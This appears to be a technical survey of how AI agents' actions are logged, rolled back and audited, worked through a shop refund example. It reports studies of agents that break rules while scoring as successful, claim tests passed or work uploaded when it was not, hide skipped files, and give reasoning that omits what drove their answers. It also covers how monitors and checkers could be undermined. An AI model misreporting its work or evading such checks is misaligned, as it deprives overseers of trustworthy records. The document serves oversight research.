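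Zhuang and colleagues tested the system on MettleBench, their own set of 82 engineering tasks with several requirements each. After each failed submission, the benchmark told the agent which requirement it had failed to meet first. With GPT-5.4, the share of tasks completed was:

| What the agent did after a failed submission | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Carried on from where it was | 62.2% |
| Started again with notes on its failures | 78.0% |
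| Could return to an earlier step with AgentRewind | 87.8% |

The advantage was much smaller across all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents completed 83.1% with AgentRewind and 78.7% by carrying on, a difference of four tasks. MettleBench may suit AgentRewind unusually well, because many of its tasks involve operations that are hard to reverse by other means. Both benchmarks measured whether the agent finished its work, not whether the log was complete.

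AgentRewind restores only files in the agent's workspace. When it rewinds, it neither repeats nor undoes network requests and calls to outside services. L3M has the same limit when it rewinds an agent.

This creates a new way to pay the customer twice. Suppose the support agent issues the refund, makes a mistake later in the case and returns to a step before the refund. Its conversation no longer contains the refund call, but the customer still has her 25 dollars. If the agent didn't mention the refund in its note, it may well issue a second one when it reads the complaint again.

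An experiment by Zhuang and colleagues suggests that such a mismatch makes an agent complete fewer tasks. When they changed AgentRewind to restore the conversation but not the files, the agent completed 43.9% of the MettleBench tasks, compared with 62.2% when it could not go back at all. The experiment concerned files, but a credit or an email that remains after a rewind creates the same mismatch.

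A rewind can mislead a reviewer too. AgentRewind starts a new log file each time the agent goes back, with a header that identifies the run and step it continued from. The refund call would be in the older file, among the steps the agent abandoned. In an ARIES log, abandoned steps have compensation records, which show that the database reversed them. Nothing reversed the refund, so a reviewer who wants to know everything the agent did has to read the abandoned steps as carefully as the ones it kept.

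## State changes as the record of an agent's work

An opaque call such as run_script("fix_refunds.py") does not show which customers received money, but the shop can find out by comparing its database before and after the call. The difference, called a state delta, depends on what the call did, not on how the agent described it.

### Making a delta

To make a delta, a program takes snapshots of the environment before and after the agent works, then compares them. It matches objects by an identifier, such as a customer number or a file's path. An object that is only in the second snapshot is new, one that is only in the first is gone, and one whose contents differ between the two has changed.

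For the whole support case, the delta of the shop's database is short:

| Object | Before | After | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit of customer 58 | 40 | 75 | Changed |
| Refund for order 7714 | None | 25 dollars | Created |

If the snapshots cover the whole database, the reviewer also learns that every other row is the same as before. The reviewer can't learn this from a log of calls, because the log may be missing a call.

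The changes a program reports depend on how it identifies each item. If an agent renames a file, a program that matches files by path reports one deleted file and one new file. Git, the version control system most programmers use, guesses at renames by looking for files with similar contents.

The developer also has to choose the unit of comparison:

| Unit | What the delta contains for the credit |
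|---|---|
| Byte | Page 12, byte 96: 28 before, 4B after |
| Line | The customer's line in a text export, before and after |
| Row | Customer 58: credit 40 before, 75 after |
| Object | Customer account 58 has changed |

A list of changed bytes can include rows that the database only moved. Lines suit program code, but a tool that tidies the layout can change every line of a file without changing what the program does. Listing changed objects, such as accounts, makes the list shorter, but an account might combine the credit, the address and past orders, and the reviewer has to open it to see which of these changed. For the shop, the best choice is probably to list changed rows with their column values.

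Some fields, such as the time of a customer's last visit, change by themselves. Leaving them out makes the delta easier to read, but the reviewer will miss any improper change to those fields.

### One call or the whole task

Suppose the agent first refunds 25 dollars to customer 85 by mistake. It notices the error, takes the money back and deletes the refund row, then refunds customer 58. Customer 85 has 20 dollars both before and after the task, so the delta for the whole task does not include her. She may still have received an email about a refund, and she could have spent the money while she had it.

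Snapshots before and after every call would show both the mistaken refund and its reversal. They can also separate the refund from the loyalty program's 10 dollars. If the credit is 65 dollars after the refund call and 75 before the next call, the extra money arrived between the two calls, so the agent probably did not add it unless an earlier call left a program running in the background. But if the loyalty program runs during the refund call, the snapshots show only a combined change of 35 dollars. Snapshots also miss any change that a script makes and reverses within a single call.

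Frequent snapshots need not take up much space. Git stores each file under a hash of its contents, so a second snapshot reuses the stored copy of every unchanged file. For a database, the shop could archive the log and use point-in-time recovery to reconstruct the two states only when somebody asks for them.

### Two records in OpenDev

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source coding agent that records changes to files in both a log of operations and a series of snapshots.

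The operation log has an entry for every file the agent creates, modifies or deletes through OpenDev's own tools. Each entry contains the type of operation, the path, the time and the file's previous contents, which serve as a before image. When the user asks for an undo, OpenDev reverses the operation in the latest entry. It deletes a file the agent created, or restores the previous contents of a file the agent modified or deleted.

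OpenDev undoes changes using a list in memory of the last 50 operations. According to Bui, this has been enough in practice because users rarely undo anything older than the last dozen or so. OpenDev also writes the entries to a file on disk, but if the write fails, the agent carries on. This would break a database's write-ahead rule, and it means the agent may have changed a file even if there is no entry for the change.

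The log also omits changes that shell commands make. For example, `npm install`, which installs software packages, can modify the file package-lock.json. OpenDev's tools did not write that file, so the log has no entry for it.

OpenDev fills this gap with snapshots, which it keeps in a *shadow repository*, a Git repository separate from the user's own. At every step that modifies files, it takes a snapshot of the project directory and records its hash. To undo changes, it compares the current files with the snapshot and restores those that differ. This works regardless of which program changed the files, so it can also reverse the effects of `npm install` in that directory.

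The shadow repository skips files that the user's own repository ignores, which keeps out the bulky files that software builds generate. The ignored files often also include ones that hold passwords or local settings. If the agent changes one of these with a shell command, neither record will contain the change. Both records also omit effects on databases and outside services.

A snapshot does not identify who changed a file. If the user edits a file while the agent is working, the edit becomes part of the delta, and an undo could discard it. The operation log is better in this respect because all its entries come from the agent's tools.

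OpenDev regularly removes data more than seven days old from the shadow repository. That limit is reasonable for undoing mistakes, but a reviewer who looks two weeks later may find the snapshots gone.

### Checkpoints in Claude Code

Claude Code also saves earlier versions of files, called checkpoints. It creates one at each user prompt, according to Anthropic's documentation as of late September 2026. One prompt can start an hour of work, and the user cannot rewind to a point in the middle of it.

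The checkpoints cover only edits that Claude makes with its file-editing tools. If Claude runs a shell command that changes or deletes a file, rewinding does not bring the old version back. Anthropic's kit for building other agents has the same limit. In Claude Code, rewinding also leaves in place:

- most edits by subagents, which are helper agents that the main agent starts;
- edits by the user or by another session, unless they happen to affect the same files;
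- changes to files that the system reaches through certain kinds of link, though in this case Claude Code displays a warning with the number of files it skipped.

Claude Code keeps the file versions for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and, by default, deletes them about 30 days after the session's last checkpoint. Anthropic describes checkpoints as a way to recover quickly within a session and recommends Git for permanent history.

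The user can restore the files, the conversation or both. Restoring only the conversation leaves the agent with files it has no record of changing. Zhuang and colleagues tested the same kind of mismatch and found that it made agents complete fewer tasks.

Covering only the editing tools makes sense for a convenient undo, since the program can determine in advance which file each tool will change, but it is a poor basis for deciding what an agent did, because agents do much of their work in the shell.

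### Restoring an agent's memory

Some agents keep a *memory*, a store of facts they can use in later conversations. The support agent might note that customer 58 prefers store credit to a card refund. If the note is wrong, it could affect every future case with her.

*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) saves a snapshot of an agent's entire memory after every write, with a short description of what changed. A user can ask in ordinary language to go back, for example to before the agent learned about a trip to Paris. ChronoMem then searches the descriptions by keyword and by meaning, combines the results, uses another model to choose the best match, and restores that snapshot.

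For their tests, Su and colleagues adapted two benchmarks with long conversations, LoCoMo and MemoryAgentBench. The agent took in the whole conversation, received a request to return to an earlier point, and then answered questions as if nothing later had happened. These are the results with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024:

| | LoCoMo | MemoryAgentBench |
|---|---|---|
| ChronoMem chose exactly the right version | 20.5% | 33.4% |
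| Score on questions after ChronoMem's rollback | 36.1% | 53.8% |
| Score when the agent only searched its memory for relevant facts | 28.9% | 35.5% |
| Score when the agent saw the full history and had to ignore the later part | 19.3% | 21.3% |

The text of the paper gives 39.4% instead of 33.4% for choosing the right version on MemoryAgentBench, without explaining the difference.

Removing the later facts worked better than telling the model to ignore them. However, on LoCoMo, ChronoMem chose the wrong version about four times out of five. A wrong choice is hard to correct because ChronoMem deletes all later versions after a rollback. It would be safer to show the user the chosen version and ask for confirmation before rolling back. Developers can also avoid the search by giving ChronoMem the version number.

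*MemTxn* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) deals with updates that go wrong inside the memory's database. It keeps every version of each fact and a map of which version is active. It saves this map before an update, and after a fault it restores the map and checks that the memory is consistent.

The researchers deliberately caused faults that persisted after the database restarted. In the hardest tests, the memory had 64 active facts and each fault affected 16 of them. MemTxn restored the complete map in all 272 runs. A simpler method, which undid the change to a single fact, failed in all 136 runs where the database had saved only part of the update or where its record of events no longer matched its contents. An update meant for one fact can damage others, and a snapshot protects them even if nobody knows which ones the update changed.

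Cui and colleagues did not test repeated faults or several programs changing the memory at once. Restoring the whole map would presumably deactivate a fact added meanwhile in another conversation, much as restoring a before image of the credit would erase the loyalty program's 10 dollars. MemTxn also relies on another program to detect the fault.

Restoring an agent's memory to an earlier state does not reverse anything outside that memory. If the agent loses its note of a refund, it may pay the customer again. The same can happen after rewinding a conversation.

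### Grading an agent by the final state

Benchmarks use state deltas to decide whether an agent has succeeded. In τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench, an agent handles customer requests to an airline or a shop, with a language model playing the customer. The grader compares the final database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. In some tasks it also checks what the agent told the customer. If the refund were a task in one of these benchmarks, the correct final database would differ from the initial one only by 25 dollars more credit for customer 58 and one new refund row.

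A grader can instead compare the agent's calls with a list of correct calls. That can penalize a sensible agent for looking up the order before the customer when the list puts the customer first. Comparing final states allows the lookups to happen in either sequence.

Checking the final database also finds mistakes that the tools do not report. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini, a cheap model from 2024, on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, where a tool can cancel a ticket even if the airline's policy forbids it. In 78% of the failures, the final database was wrong although no tool had returned an error, so a reviewer who looked only for errors in the log of calls would have missed them.

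Reddy and colleagues then added small programs that checked certain calls against the database and the policy before the calls ran. The agent's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a larger repeat of the experiment found nearly the same gain. Almost all of the gain came from the program that checked cancellations.

The τ²-bench grader reruns the recorded calls on a fresh copy of the database, without the experiment's new checks. It could therefore have carried out a cancellation that the checks had blocked in the original run, so the researchers removed the blocked calls from the record before grading. Anyone who calculates a delta from a log of calls has to know which calls took effect.

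Grading by final state also makes mistakes. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) reports τ-bench tasks in which an agent took a legitimate alternative route and the database check marked it as a failure. It also reports accidental successes, in which the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never carried out the action, and the unchanged database happened to be correct.

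A benchmark's developers know the correct final state because they wrote the task, but the shop has to work it out for each case, for instance by checking whether it really charged the customer twice. Other programs and customers also change the shop's database while the agent works.

### The right result by the wrong route

The same final state can result from careful work, a series of failed attempts or a breach of the rules. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured the failed attempts by checking whether each call was valid when the agent made it. A call was invalid if, for example, it used an identifier that did not exist yet or skipped a step that the tool required.

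One of their agents used GPT-5.4 and followed an unchecked plan. On 200 tasks from BFCL v3, a benchmark of function calls, it reached the correct result in 94% of runs, but all its calls were valid in only 47%, so at least about half of the successful runs included an invalid call. When a language model checked the plan first, the share of runs with only valid calls rose to 94%. Most failed calls are harmless if the tool rejects them, but a manager might want to know that the agent tried three wrong order numbers before it found the right one.

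Breaking a rule is more serious. Cao and colleagues ran three models on τ-bench and counted a run as successful only if it also had no violations:

| Model and domain | Correct result | Correct result without violations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 79% | 58% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, shop | 61% | 27% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral Large 3, shop | 68% | 16% |
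| Mistral Large 3, airline | 40% | 9% |

Depending on the model and domain, 27% to 78% of the successful runs therefore had at least one violation. The grading method can also change which model looks better. In the shop domain, Mistral Large 3 scored higher than Kimi K2 Thinking when only results counted, but lower when violations counted too.

These violations include false statements to the customer, such as an invented rule or a wrong price. Forbidden actions made up only 24% to 35% of the violations in the airline runs that the researchers examined by hand. A language model found the violations, and the researchers confirmed about 94% to 95% of the 131 airline runs it had flagged. They did not check the runs it had passed, so it may have missed some violations.

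*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) reports an even higher figure. Its program extracts rules from an agent's instructions and uses a language model to check the agent's runs against them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke at least one rule in 48 (83%) of the 58 runs for which it received a perfect score on τ²-bench.

Many of these violations were minor. The most common was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. In one run, the agent correctly cancelled two duplicate bookings but lost points for telling the customer that her itinerary "now makes more sense". The 83% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often agents do something dangerous. Sharma and colleagues found a more worrying pattern in another model, o4-mini, which changed an account without a required identity check seven times, though not necessarily in runs with a perfect score.

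In the shop, a refund would leave the same credit and the same refund row whether or not the agent checked the customer's identity. If someone other than customer 58 wrote in, the agent may also have told a stranger about her orders.

### What the delta of the refund leaves out

Like a physical log, the delta of the refund does not show customer data that the agent read but did not change, and taking more snapshots would not help. The shop needs a record of the reads, such as the agent's tool calls or the database's access log.

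The email is missing too, unless the email service lets the shop copy its list of sent messages. If it does, the shop can include that list in its snapshots, and the email will appear in the delta as a new object.

The order of steps can matter as much as the result. Suppose a shop requires a manager's approval for refunds of more than 20 dollars and stores each approval in a table. If the agent pays a refund at 10:00 and gets the approval at 10:05, the database ends up with the same two rows as if the agent had gotten approval first. Snapshots taken before and after each call would show the order. So would a timestamp in each row, provided that the database sets it and the agent cannot change it.

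Because the loyalty program added 10 dollars, a check that requires the credit to rise by exactly 25 dollars would report an error even though the agent did everything right. A check that accepts any increase of at least 25 dollars would avoid this error, but it would also approve the case if the agent had paid out 35. Other changes can hide the refund. If the customer spent 25 dollars while the case was open and the loyalty program did not run, her credit would be 40 dollars before and after. The reviewer needs another record, such as the log of calls, to find out who caused which part of a difference.

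Some services allow no snapshot. If the shop returned the money to the customer's card, the record of the payment would be in a payment company's database, which the shop cannot copy. The shop could ask the company for the status of order 7714 before and after the agent's call, which would give a delta for that order. But the shop would miss a second refund on a different order unless it also asked about that one.

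The answers also come at slightly different times. The shop might copy its own database at 10:00:00 and hear from the payment company at 10:00:03. A refund that goes through in between will appear in the company's answer but not in the shop's snapshot, even though both are correct.

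## Statements of purpose as the record of an agent's work

A log can show that the agent called the refund tool for order 7714, and a comparison of states can show that the customer's credit rose. Neither shows whether the shop owed her the money. To judge that, a reviewer needs to know why the agent issued the refund. The agent may have given its reason in a note attached to the call, a description of the finished work or a message to the user.

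### Four meanings of "intent"

People who build and study agents use "intent" for several different things:

| Meaning | Example |
|---|---|
| The user's request | "You charged me twice for order 7714" |
| The intended command | refund(order=7714, amount=25) |
| The stated reason | "Return the duplicate charge on order 7714" |
| The model's written reasoning | "Two charges of 25 dollars, a minute apart. Probably a duplicate, so a refund is allowed" |

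Written reasoning, also called a *chain of thought*, is text that a model generates while working toward an answer. The stated reason usually comes from the same model, but it is a short account for someone else to read.

In LogAct, Balakrishnan and colleagues use "intention" to mean an intended command. They store the user's message and the model's response as separate types of entry, so readers have to look in the model's responses for any reasons behind a command.

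The request can have more than one source. If a customer asks for 50 dollars but the shop's rules allow only a refund of the duplicate 25-dollar charge, an agent that pays 50 does what the customer wanted but breaks the shop's rules.

### Why recovery logs contain no reasons

Of these four, a recovery log needs only the intended command or the values it produced. Recovery would be impossible without the 25 in the record "add 25", but adding "because the shop charged her twice" would not affect it. Even the "semantics" in the name ARIES refers to which operations can safely overlap, not to their purpose.

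Developers of agents can therefore borrow the write-ahead rule from databases, but ARIES offers no method for using or checking a reason.

One could object that a transaction's name already indicates its purpose. VoltDB logs the name of each stored procedure, and "refund" is more informative than "add 25". The shop could write two procedures, refund_duplicate_charge and goodwill_credit, so that the log would show which kind of payment the agent had made.

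These names express the purpose for which a developer wrote each procedure, but an agent could call one for a different reason. For example, it could call refund_duplicate_charge to calm an angry customer. Recovery does not depend on the name's meaning. If the shop renamed the procedure p17 in both the code and the log, replay would produce the same credits.

The name becomes much better evidence if the procedure checks the condition that the name states. For example, refund_duplicate_charge could look up the payments for order 7714 and issue a refund only if it finds two matching charges. A successful refund would then show that the procedure found two charges, whatever the agent's reason for calling it. This works for reasons that a developer can foresee and check in code. It works less well for open-ended tasks such as repairing a program, where an agent may have a different reason for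 every edit.

### What a purpose adds

A stated purpose gives the reviewer something specific to check. "Return the duplicate charge on order 7714" implies that the shop charged the customer twice, which the reviewer can look up in the payment records. If there was only one charge, the refund was a mistake. If the agent had written "apologize for the late delivery", the reviewer would have checked the delivery date and the rules for goodwill payments instead.

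A statement of purpose can also summarize many calls in one claim. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) studied 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of recordings of developers working with coding agents. The median session had 59 actions, and the median final report contained four claims.

Suppose an agent makes 59 calls whose stated purpose is to "stop the payment page from charging customers twice after a timeout". A manager can decide whether that was the right task without reading any of the calls. The purpose also helps a reviewer who does read them notice a call that does not fit, such as one that edits customers' addresses.

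### What a purpose cannot do

Nobody can restore the customer's credit from the statement "return the duplicate charge on order 7714", because it does not include the old credit, the new credit or the amount of the refund.

A statement of purpose is also not evidence that what it says is true. Suppose the agent mistook a temporary hold on the customer's card for a second charge. The same model would write the reason, so the reason would contain the same mistake. A reviewer who checked the reason only against the agent's other notes would find no inconsistency.

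Short summaries also leave out most of the work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the average report referred to only 9.4% of the session's actions. They matched each claim to at most one action, so the figure mostly reflects the length of the reports. Four claims can match at most four of 59 actions, or 7%. Even so, the figure is a reason not to treat a report as a list of everything the agent did.

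### How accurately agents describe their work

Coding agents often submit their work as a *pull request*, a proposed change to a program with a description for the people who review it. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests from five agents. They gave each one a score based on three questions:

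- Does the length of the description suit the amount of changed code?
- Did the agent change the types of files that the description mentions?
- Does the wording fit the type of task?

By this measure, 406 descriptions (1.7%) clearly failed to match the code. The share ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. The true share is probably higher, because the score detected only 55% of the clear mismatches in a hand-labeled sample.

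The researchers also sorted 432 partly or wholly wrong descriptions by their main problem. Of these, 45.4% claimed a change that the agent had not made, and 22.0% left out significant changes.

People find much higher error rates when they compare individual claims with the record of the agent's work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) did this for 435 randomly chosen reports from SWE-chat in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They found at least one unfaithful claim, meaning one that the record contradicted or did not support, in 162 reports (37%).

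Agents that made false claims had often done real work. In one case, which the researchers found separately through a user's complaint, an agent merged two versions of a program, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the work to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user wanted to update had not changed.

The 1.7% and 37% figures are compatible because Gong and colleagues counted only descriptions that clearly failed to match the code as a whole, while Yang and colleagues counted any report with at least one unsupported claim. The higher figure is more relevant to a reviewer who relies on individual claims.

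In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents admit to unfinished work. They gave twelve models up to five file-review tasks each, such as a security check of a billing program, and asked them to report how they had scoped the review. The files were small enough for every model to process. The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line that appeared only in that file.

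In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4% of these incomplete runs, it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unopened files. That share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

The researchers had planted defects in the files, so they could measure what the agents overlooked:

| What the agent did | Planted defects it missed |
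|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and did not mention it | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 58.2% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 76.8% |

The agents that admitted to skipping files missed the most defects, but their users at least knew that the review was incomplete. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary work, because the researchers designed the tasks to require long, thorough reading. A language model also judged what each report claimed.

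All three studies mainly checked what agents said they had done, which is easier to check than the reasons they gave. Yang and colleagues provide some evidence about reasons from a separate set of 339 claims that agents conceded were false or unsupported after users challenged them. In 25 of these (7.4%), the agent gave a cause that the evidence did not establish. For example, one agent blamed silent audio on a particular software component, although no test had isolated that component.

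The true share of wrong reasons may be higher than 7.4%, since users can notice a program that still fails more easily than a wrong explanation. In the shop, the agent might write that it refunded the customer "because the payment system charged her twice after a timeout". The payment records could confirm the two charges even if the agent had invented the timeout.

### Whether written reasoning shows what drove the answer

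A model's written reasoning may seem more trustworthy than its final report, because the model writes it while working on the problem. Researchers call this reasoning *faithful* if it reflects what led to the answer.

A common test of faithfulness uses hints. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a version with multiple-choice questions:

1. The model answers a question.
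2. The researchers ask the question again, after adding a sentence such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", where B is an option the model did not choose.
3. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor.

If a model switches to a hinted answer without mentioning the hint, its stated reasoning has probably left out something that influenced its answer. According to the overview in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained to reason often acknowledged relying on hints less than 20% of the time.

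*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* disputes the usual reading of such results. It argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. It also points out that a model may mention the hint while checking its answer even though the hint had no influence. Its experiments used three fairly small models, with about 3 to 8 billion parameters, so they may be weak evidence about the models behind current agents.

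Other researchers change the reasoning itself, by cutting it short, inserting a mistake or rephrasing it, and see whether the answer changes. If a model gives the same answer after they insert a serious mistake, the answer probably did not depend on that part of the reasoning.

The results vary with the model and the test. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than similar models without reasoning training. That study used only one kind of hint, in which the user suggests an answer. *Lie to Me* also distinguishes faithfulness from *monitorability*, which is how well a reader can use the reasoning to keep watch on the model. Reasoning can be entirely accurate and still omit the factor a reviewer most needs to know about.

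Suppose the customer threatens to post a bad review, and the agent's reasoning mentions only the duplicate charge. Both the threat and the charge could have contributed to the refund. The shop could run the same complaint many times in a test environment, with and without the threat. If the agent gave refunds much more often with the threat, its reasoning would be an incomplete account of why it gives them.

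An agent's reasoning can help an investigator even when it is imperfect. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reviewed a security incident involving OpenAI's agents, and one of its main sources was a set of about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning.

If an agent writes "the rules forbid this refund, but the customer is angry", the reviewer has a good reason to look closely at the case. Reviewers learn much less from reasoning that contains nothing suspicious, because the model may have left something out.

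### Running the task again from its purpose

A statement of purpose contains no values, commands or responses, so it can be replayed only by running the agent again. An agent asked to "return the duplicate charge on order 7714" might add store credit one day and refund the customer's card the next.

Khatchadourian ran each financial problem three times, and the runs usually reached the same decision by different sequences of tools. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured this variation in more detail. Six models from 2024 and 2025 carried out 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. Each model attempted each task ten times. The simulated tools always gave the same response to the same call, so any difference between runs came from the model.

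Yagubyan compared every pair of runs in two ways. The first measure compares the order of the tools:

similarity = 1 − (number of edits) / (length of the longer sequence)

An edit inserts, removes or replaces one tool. Suppose one run looks up the order, checks the payments and issues the refund, while another skips the payment check. One edit turns the first sequence into the second, and the longer sequence has three steps, so the similarity is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67.

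The second measure compares the arguments of the two calls at each step. It divides the number of arguments the calls share by the number of distinct arguments across both. For example, refund(order=7714, amount=25) and refund(order=7714, amount=20) share the order number and have three distinct arguments (the order number and two amounts), so they score 1/3.

| | Order of tools | Arguments |
|---|---|---|
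| All tasks | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Vague requests | 0.79 | 0.52 |

The models therefore usually chose similar tools but often gave them different arguments. Many of these differences were harmless, such as a reworded search, and runs with more varied arguments were not clearly less successful. However, a different refund amount would matter.

A statement of purpose is often vaguer than the original request, so the lower scores for vague requests are probably a better guide to how well an agent would perform if given only the purpose.

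*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) found similar variation in a search task. Four models answered 200 questions ten times each, using tools to search for and read documents. Ten runs on the same question contained an average of 2.3 different sequences of actions for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lowest of the four models, and 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B, the highest.

Models were correct more often on questions where their runs produced at most two different sequences (82% to 87%, depending on the model) than on questions with at least four (41% to 65%). Part of this gap arose because hard questions cause both errors and variation. On 5.5% to 10% of the questions, a model behaved consistently across runs but still got the answer wrong.

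Small differences between runs can build up on longer tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes an experiment that ran six coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), success rates across 60,000 attempts on this benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points from run to run. The attempts began to diverge within the first few percent of the generated text. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, reports the most variation on complex tasks involving several applications.

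Newer models can have very stable scores. In *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extend web applications, the standard deviation of the overall grade across three runs was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for Claude Opus 4.8. An agent with a stable grade may still have taken different actions in each run, since different programs can earn the same grade.

### Reasons written before and after the action

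An agent can state its purpose before it acts, as a plan, or afterwards, as a report. The timing affects what a reviewer can learn from the statement.

An agent writes its plan before it knows how the work will turn out, so it cannot adjust the plan to fit the result. A person or a program can also read the plan and stop the action. But the agent may not follow its plan. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write a plan and then carry out a task. The tasks came from four benchmarks and included shopping on websites and repairing software. The researchers checked whether the agent had completed every checkable step in the planned order, allowing extra actions in between.

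Agents kept to their plans in only 12% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. They did worse with long plans. On one web benchmark, Qwen3.6-35B kept to 66% of its shortest plans but only 5% of those with more than ten steps. The test is strict, because missing one step counts as failure. Departing from a plan can also be sensible. If an agent plans to refund a customer for a duplicate charge and then finds only one charge, it should not issue the refund.

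A report can explain such a change of plan, but it can also make the work look more orderly than it was. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested whether reports resemble the plan more than the actions. They sorted the steps in the plan (P), the log of actions (L) and the report (R) into six types, such as reading, writing and running a program. They then calculated:

drift = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

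Here LCS is the length of the longest sequence of steps that two records share in the same order, with gaps allowed, and |R| is the number of steps in the report. Suppose the plan is to read a file, change it and run the tests, but the agent never runs the tests. If the report lists all three steps as done, the drift is 3/3 − 2/3, or 1/3. A positive number means the report is closer to the plan than to the actions.

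The median drift across 2,327 sessions was zero, so reports did not generally favor the plan. But drift rose as agents departed further from their plans. The researchers conclude that agents that have abandoned a plan lean back toward it in their reports.

Part of this pattern follows from the formula. Drift can be positive only when the agent departs from the plan, because if the agent carried out every planned step in order, any sequence that the report shares with the plan is also in the log. Some connection would therefore probably appear even if agents wrote their reports at random. The researchers accounted for the lengths of the three records, but this does not remove the problem.

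Their individual examples are more convincing. One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running any tests. Another reported it had uploaded its changes, but the log showed no upload.

The most useful record of the refund would include both kinds of statement. Before acting, the agent might write "check whether the shop charged order 7714 twice, and refund 25 dollars if it did". Afterwards, it might write "found two charges and refunded one". The reviewer could then see what the agent was supposed to establish before paying and what it claims to have found.

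The system has to record when the agent wrote each statement. If an agent could add or edit a "plan" after paying a refund, the reviewer could not tell the plan from a report. LogAct establishes the timing of the model's responses by logging them before it runs the command.

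## Checking the levels against each other

An agent's stated reason, its tool call and the resulting change in the database can each look correct alone, so a reviewer usually has to compare them to find a mistake. The comparison requires a definition of what counts as agreement, and records that don't all come from the same source.

### When a log matches its environment

Balakrishnan and colleagues define when LogAct's log agrees with the environment. Suppose LogAct committed to a sequence of n commands. E₀ is the environment at the start, and Eₖ is the environment after the agent's software has supposedly run the first k commands. The log and the environment are *consistent* if, for every k up to n, faithfully executing the first k commands on E₀ produces Eₖ.

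For the refund, E₀ has a credit of 40 dollars, no refund row for order 7714 and no email. The only command is refund(order=7714, amount=25), so E₁ should have a credit of 65 dollars, one refund row and one email to the customer. If the credit is 65 but the email never went out, the log and the environment are inconsistent.

The definition covers every k because errors can cancel out. Suppose the log contains the mistaken refund to customer 85, its reversal and the refund to customer 58. Software that skipped the first two commands would leave the same final credits as software that ran all three. Their results differ only after the first command, when customer 85 should have 45 dollars but would still have 20 if the software skipped it.

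To apply the definition, the reviewer has to know what faithful execution would have produced. The reviewer can find out by rerunning the commands on a copy of the database with emails switched off, much as the τ²-bench grader does. But if the refund tool has a bug that also overwrites the customer's address, the copy will get the same wrong address and the databases will match. Rerunning the tool tests whether the agent's software ran the logged commands, but testing the tool itself requires a separate description of what a refund should change.

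The definition also assumes that only the agent changes the environment, but the loyalty program changes it too. A faithful refund turns 40 into 65, but the reviewer finds 75. Balakrishnan and colleagues give a weaker definition. Let Êₖ be the actual environment immediately before command k. The log and the environment are consistent if, for every k, executing Iₖ on Êₖ faithfully reflects Iₖ. The refund passes this test whether it came before the loyalty credit (40 to 65) or after (50 to 75).

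The weaker form needs better evidence, because the reviewer has to know the state just before and just after each command. A row-level log can record both states for the credit, since the refund transaction locks the row while changing it.

Sharing the environment with other programs also removes a useful check. If only the agent can change the environment, any change that no logged command explains points to an unlogged action. In a shared environment, an agent that secretly gave somebody 10 dollars between two logged commands would pass this check, because the money could have come from another program. To rule this out, the reviewer has to find another program's record for every change the agent's log doesn't explain. Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest reducing the problem by dividing the data among agents, giving one agent control of all access to a database, or using locks.

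A consistent log can still describe harmful actions. LogAct's checking programs may approve a bad command, which can have three outcomes:

- The command harms only the environment. The log still matches the environment.
- The command alters the software that executes commands, so that it lies about later ones. The log no longer matches.
- The command alters the checking programs. The log still matches, but the checks have become worthless.

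Comparing the log with the environment can therefore catch only software that writes false log entries. To prevent the third outcome, LogAct's design puts the checking programs on separate infrastructure that the executing software cannot reach.

### Who writes each record

Suppose a faulty refund tool returns "credit now 65" without moving any money. The agent's software logs this output, and the model's report to the manager gives the credit as 65. The manager now has three matching statements, but all three come from the faulty tool. Agreement between records is evidence only if a mistake in one would not automatically appear in the other.

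| Writer | What it can record | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Plans, reasons and reports | Anything it overlooked or misunderstood |
| The software running the model | Requests, responses, tool calls and results | What happens inside a tool |
| The tool's provider | The request it received and the changes it made | Why the agent made the request |
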